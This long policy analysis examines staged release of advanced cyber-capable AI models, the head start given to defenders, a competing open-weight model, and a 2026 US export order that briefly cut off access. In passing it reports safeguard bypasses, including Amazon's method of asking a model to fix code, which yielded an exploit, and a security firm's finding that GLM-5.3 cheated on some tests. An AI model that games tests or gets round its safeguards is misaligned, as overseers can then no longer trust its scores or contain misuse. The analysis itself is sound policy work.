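The CyberGym result in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* is poor evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up. Zhipu itself reported the score, on a test that Anthropic had already dropped as too easy for the best models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 410 attempts at writing exploits, which are more informative because both models failed most of the time.

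Zhipu reported ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 works out at about 68% of the possible steps, so the two companies probably ran or scored the test differently. Some of GLM-5.3's scores may also be unfair, because the security company Irregular found that it cheated in some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

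Anthropic's researchers nevertheless concluded in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and so has a reason to call Zhipu's model dangerous, but it also had a reason to keep describing Mythos as unique. The evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits but is clearly weaker than Mythos 5.

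The lead time for Mythos Preview was therefore about 20 weeks, measured to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but the first one that anyone could download arrived in less than three months. Partners that joined in April got all 20 weeks, and those that joined in June got at most 12. Security teams admitted in October got no head start over attackers using GLM-5.3, although Mythos 5 was still a better tool. When Garrity checked in early September, just after the head start ended, maintainers had patched 421 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

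### What would have happened without staging

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 in February 2019, or if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2, which could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, that the model was never very dangerous, or that the people misusing it kept quiet.

The evidence on Glasswing is just as ambiguous. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of them. Garrity treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that Glasswing worked, because attackers have less to exploit when defenders fix flaws first.

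Evidence from after the head start is also inconclusive. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. But victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. British officials have seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but haven't named a model.

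Comparing Glasswing's partners with other organisations wouldn't help much, because Anthropic chose partners that were already unusually important and mostly well staffed. The publicity around Glasswing also led many other organisations to scan their own code with public models, according to Anthropic.

Developers could get better evidence than a count of flaws. Anthropic could run GLM-5.3 on the old, unpatched versions of the programs its partners repaired. If GLM-5.3 found most of the flaws, the partners had used their head start to fix flaws that attackers could soon have found themselves. If it found few, most of the flaws would have been safe from attackers for a while longer even without the fixes. A developer with more suitable applicants than places could also admit them in random order and compare how quickly the early and late groups repaired their software. Neither method would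 show how many attacks the developer had prevented.

### Conditions for widening access

The record suggests three conditions for widening access. Outside testers have attacked the safeguards, defenders have installed fixes for what the model already found, and attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Their importance depends on who would get access next:

| Next step | What should be true first |
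|---|---|
| Add partners that will scan their own code | They can protect their logins and have staff to make repairs |
| Scan more of other people's code | Maintainers are fixing serious flaws about as fast as new reports arrive |
| Open the model to any vetted defender | Identity checks and monitoring work at that scale, or attackers are about to get an equal model |
| Release the model to everyone with safeguards | Outside testers have spent an agreed time attacking the safeguards and found no general way around them |
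| Publish the weights | Anyone can already download a model that is as good at writing exploits |

Under the second test, Anthropic expanded its open-source scanning too quickly. Between May and November it sent maintainers about 3,500 more reports, but the number of patches rose by only 532. These figures are not evidence against the June expansion, because many of the partners in that expansion maintain the code they scan.

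A developer shouldn't wait until every flaw is fixed before it admits more vetted defenders. Some flaws will stay open for years, and defenders outside the group will have no comparable tool when attackers get one. Untested safeguards are a much better reason to delay a public release, since a single working bypass gives strangers the model's full capabilities.

Another company's model justifies wider access only to models that are no more capable than it. GLM-5.3 was a good reason to give vetted defenders freer use of a model like Mythos Preview, but not to remove the safeguards from Mythos 5, which was considerably better at writing exploits. The developer should also rely on a third party's comparison of the models.

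The developer has an interest in when access widens, because it earns money from wider access and gets publicity from exclusive access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets a model early, because auditors might otherwise soften their findings for fear of losing access. The board could also hold the developer to conditions set before launch.

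### Conditions for halting

Some events should stop an expansion or partly reverse it:

- Someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards. The developer should then suspend the public version or send more requests to a weaker model, while vetted defenders keep their access.
- Outsiders get in by a route that the developer doesn't understand. It should add nobody until it does. Anthropic announced about 150 new partners six weeks after the press reported the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.
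- Maintainers say they can't keep up. The developer should stop sending them routine reports and pay for help with repairs, but it has no reason to stop partners from scanning their own code.
- Attackers start to exploit flaws that the developer has found but not reported. It should then report that group of flaws immediately, even if nobody has finished checking them.

All of these remedies except the last two depend on the developer still controlling the model, so publishing the weights should be the last step.

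## When a government decides who gets the model

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It barred all foreigners, which in practice cut off every customer. It then approved a list of American organisations before withdrawing the order. The government now helps developers choose the first users of new models, under rules it hasn't published.

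### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) a week before Anthropic released the two models. Under the text in the Federal Register, agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking abilities.
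2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government together select the partners that will have early access.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order bars using this process to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The White House had first wanted a 90-day review, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026).

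The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had trouble helping organisations like these.

### The shutdown of 12 June

Ten days later, before the voluntary process existed, the government imposed mandatory restrictions. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

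The restriction also applied to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable found several flaws this way and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

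Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had not been told earlier of a national security threat.

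The bypass seems to have been minor. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

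The best defence of the order is that officials could not know on 12 June whether a narrow bypass would lead to a general one. That could justify a short pause for testing, but it is a weaker argument for an order with no end date and no stated conditions for lifting it.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that his department had examined "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

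The exemption covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. This made the rule workable, because a developer can check which company an account belongs to much more easily than it can check the nationality of everyone who uses it.

| Date in 2026 | Government decision | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Vetted partners | The public |
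| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations | More than 100 US institutions | None |
| 30 June | Order withdrawn | The same institutions, with talks about adding others | The public, from 1 July |

For the last four days of the order, the listed organisations could use Mythos, which had relaxed safeguards, while nobody could buy Fable, which had strict ones. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about strangers getting around Fable's safeguards, since the government knew who the Mythos users were.

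To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's own testers apparently thought well of the old safeguards, which had prompted its order.

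Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, and gave it to only about 20 partners. The government had requested this limit but had not ordered it. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) that officials had approved each one. OpenAI did not name the partners.

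OpenAI argued that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. It agreed anyway because it thought agreeing was the surest way to get a general release within weeks. The law did not require it to agree, but the government had just shown what it could do to a developer that displeased it.

OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, did not reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools.

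### The legal basis for the June order

Under export law, a company normally checks published rules to see whether they cover its product and customer. An is-informed letter is a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for something the published rules might otherwise allow. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. Public rules often follow these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreigner.

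Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two grounds that Lutnick cited:

- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** Export regulations let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

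Both grounds have weaknesses. The 2018 law requires public notice and consultation between agencies before the department identifies an emerging technology. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

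The order also depended on treating API access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that a foreigner who uses software on an American server receives no export unless technology or source code is also transferred. A foreign Fable customer receives answers but not the weights. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website in June.

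A model's answers can do harm even when its weights stay in America, for example if Mythos writes a working exploit for a foreign spy. Mayer Brown suggests the department may have been concerned only with such offensive outputs. But the order also blocked harmless uses, such as a Canadian using Fable to edit a contract.

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed stricter limits on logging in to two models than it enforced on exporting weights in general, even though weights are much more dangerous to lose. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it has a policy of not enforcing it.

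Mayer Brown describes a more predictable option, in which the department would publish a control with technical thresholds under a category meant for newly identified technologies. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

### The lawsuit and the remote access bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It mainly argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

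The government withdrew the order a week later. No public report of a ruling or dismissal seems to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether the case is still active. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, but they can continue if the government could easily reissue it. The Commerce Department keeps the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Without a ruling, developers still don't know whether API access legally counts as an export.

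Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, would extend export controls to foreigners who reach a controlled item through a network. The House passed the bill, and the Senate received it in January 2026. ModernAction's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as in the Senate Banking Committee with no vote scheduled. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the department does not already have this power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it.

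Part of the idea may become law sooner. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the committee's chairman agreed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. One includes language on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. As described, that language concerns renting chips and would not determine whether a foreigner may log in to an American model.

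### The trusted partner programme

The voluntary process is now in use. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and says the administration had not released the framework as of 13 October. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that many companies want to become trusted partners, but that nobody outside the administration understands how the programme works.

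| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | The NSA director decides, after classified tests | The threshold, and which models exceed it |
| Who chooses the partners? | The developer and the government together | The criteria, and who decides if they disagree |
| Who is on the list? | In June, more than 100 US institutions for Mythos 5 and about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 | A full list of names, then or now |
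| What can a rejected applicant do? | The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court | Any procedure for appeal |
| May developers share covered models with foreign governments? | The order doesn't mention them | Whether the framework forbids it |

Keeping some names secret makes sense because a published list would tell foreign spies which companies to attack. This doesn't apply to the selection criteria, since telling a water company that it needs company-controlled devices and background checks would reveal nothing about the partners already on the list.

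Foreign governments have had uneven access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, after the deadline for the framework, so there was apparently no complete ban. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 in July but reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before its September release. A rule against sharing the strongest models with foreign governments before release would explain all three cases. Separate decisions by Anthropic would also explain them, and Opus 5 was a less sensitive model.

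Because of this uncertainty, a developer may promise an ally early access and then have to break the promise, or it may assume that sharing is forbidden and refuse an ally that the government would have approved.

### How allies responded

European officials had trouble getting Mythos before the June order. By 12 May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while OpenAI was already sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with EU authorities. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Washington opposed giving Mythos to more organisations at the time. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might also be trying to limit leaks. Law said the EU's AI Office, unlike the UK's institute, had no proven record as a tester.

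In early June the EU agreed with Anthropic that ENISA would get access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The export order came days later. On 1 July, after the order had ended, a Commission spokesman still hoped to intensify talks about access. ENISA got the model in September, so most of its wait came after the government had withdrawn the order, while Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over foreign partners.

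Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. The German Marshall Fund reported that trust between European and American security specialists stayed strong because they had worked together for years. The order mainly damaged European governments' willingness to rely on Washington.

At the G7 summit in France in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI met the leaders over lunch and jointly called for an American-led coalition with binding rules for frontier AI. Its members would have structured access to advanced models, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and cooperate on risks such as hacking and bioterrorism. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, similarly told Axios that trusted partners should help set the standards instead of having them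 "imposed". None of this was an agreement between governments.

Several countries were already paying for AI of their own. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, cites a count of 46 countries putting government money into some 135 national AI projects as of 2026. Many of these projects presumably began before June, so they show how many governments want an alternative rather than what the order caused. Other responses range from statements to actual purchases:

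| Response | What governments have committed |
|---|---|
| 135 national AI projects | Public money, but the count gives no total |
| The coalition discussed at the G7 | Nothing; it is a request from three companies |
| Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on supply chains that the EU joined in June | Cooperation on chips and minerals |
| The European Commission's technology sovereignty package and the new long-term EU budget | More resources for technology in general; a long-term budget sets limits that yearly budgets then fill |
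| The EU's July plan on cybersecurity and AI | Aims to improve testing of models and secure access to them |
| French and German intelligence agencies replacing the American company Palantir | Purchases, but of data analysis software |

Nothing in this list is a clear case of a government spending new money on a frontier model because of the June order. It may be too early, since building such a model takes years.

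### The case for government control

The government may have secret intelligence about a partner that a developer can't get, such as whether a network administrator works for a foreign intelligence service. This is a strong argument in general, but the SK Telecom dispute does little to support it, because the White House never published the basis for its objection.

A second argument is that the government is more accountable than Anthropic. When Anthropic decides which countries' hospitals get its best defensive tool, neither people in those countries nor American voters have much say. Officials have to answer to Congress and the courts, and within two weeks of the June order they faced a lawsuit and 12 questions from the four House members. Anthropic partly agrees, and said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent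 and fair process.

A government could also require every American developer to meet the same minimum standard for safeguards. A strict developer can't stop distillers such as Zhipu from moving to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a possible basis for such a standard. Their proposal scores a safeguard bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would apparently score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. A government that used the scale would have to explain why a bypass with a low score justified a worldwide ban.

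Officials can also point to results. The Commerce Department's spokesman stressed how quickly the department had dealt with its concerns, and Anthropic did repair the bypass and promise government testers earlier access. But Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and might have repaired the bypass without an order.

### The case against it

The June order was inconsistent, because GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable but stayed on sale. The House members asked whether the department had evaluated other models the same way and what would persuade it to end the restriction. Without those answers, developers can't design a model to meet the government's requirements.

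Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in February. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, although the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request to OpenAI. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing who got each model without any law, process or oversight.

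The effect on defence is easier to estimate. Even the approved American organisations lost two weeks with Mythos 5 because of the order, and partners that joined Project Glasswing in June had a head start of at most 12 weeks. ENISA got the model after that head start was over. The order did not restrict attackers who used other companies' models. It took time from defenders when they had the most to gain, though nobody has shown that a particular attack succeeded because of it.

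The argument about trust is mainly historical. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic, and President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens. Kerry recalls that this reassurance alarmed everyone else and sent them looking for alternatives to American technology. The government later made its surveillance more transparent, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

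The comparison is imperfect because the surveillance had been secret and the June order lasted less than three weeks. The EU kept asking for Mythos afterwards, so it had not given up on American models. But a country can keep using a product while it prepares to replace it, as some buyers of American weapons have done. A. J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would benefit if governments replaced American models, told Axios that governments plan to work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't".

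Most of these objections concern how the government acted in June, and a better process could address many of them. The Pentagon already has to record its reasons when it refuses to share a military secret with an ally. The Commerce Department could do the same for AI models, publish its criteria, and give a developer a few days to repair a minor fault before ordering a shutdown. It could also limit an order to hacking requests, or to countries of concern. But allies would still depend on decisions made in Washington under any American procedure.

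### Preparing for another order

A developer can limit the damage from a future order by recording the country and legal status of every organisation that uses its restricted model. With such a record, Anthropic could have switched off Mythos for only some partners if the government had accepted a list of organisations from the start. This approach would not work for Fable, because verifying the nationality of hundreds of millions of users would be slow and intrusive.

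Before foreign partners sign up, the developer should also tell them that Washington may end their access without notice. A partner that relies on the model to protect a hospital or a power grid needs a substitute it has already tested, preferably one that the same order would not cover. When the EU lost its chance to use Mythos in June, it still had GPT-5.5-Cyber, but that also came from an American company.
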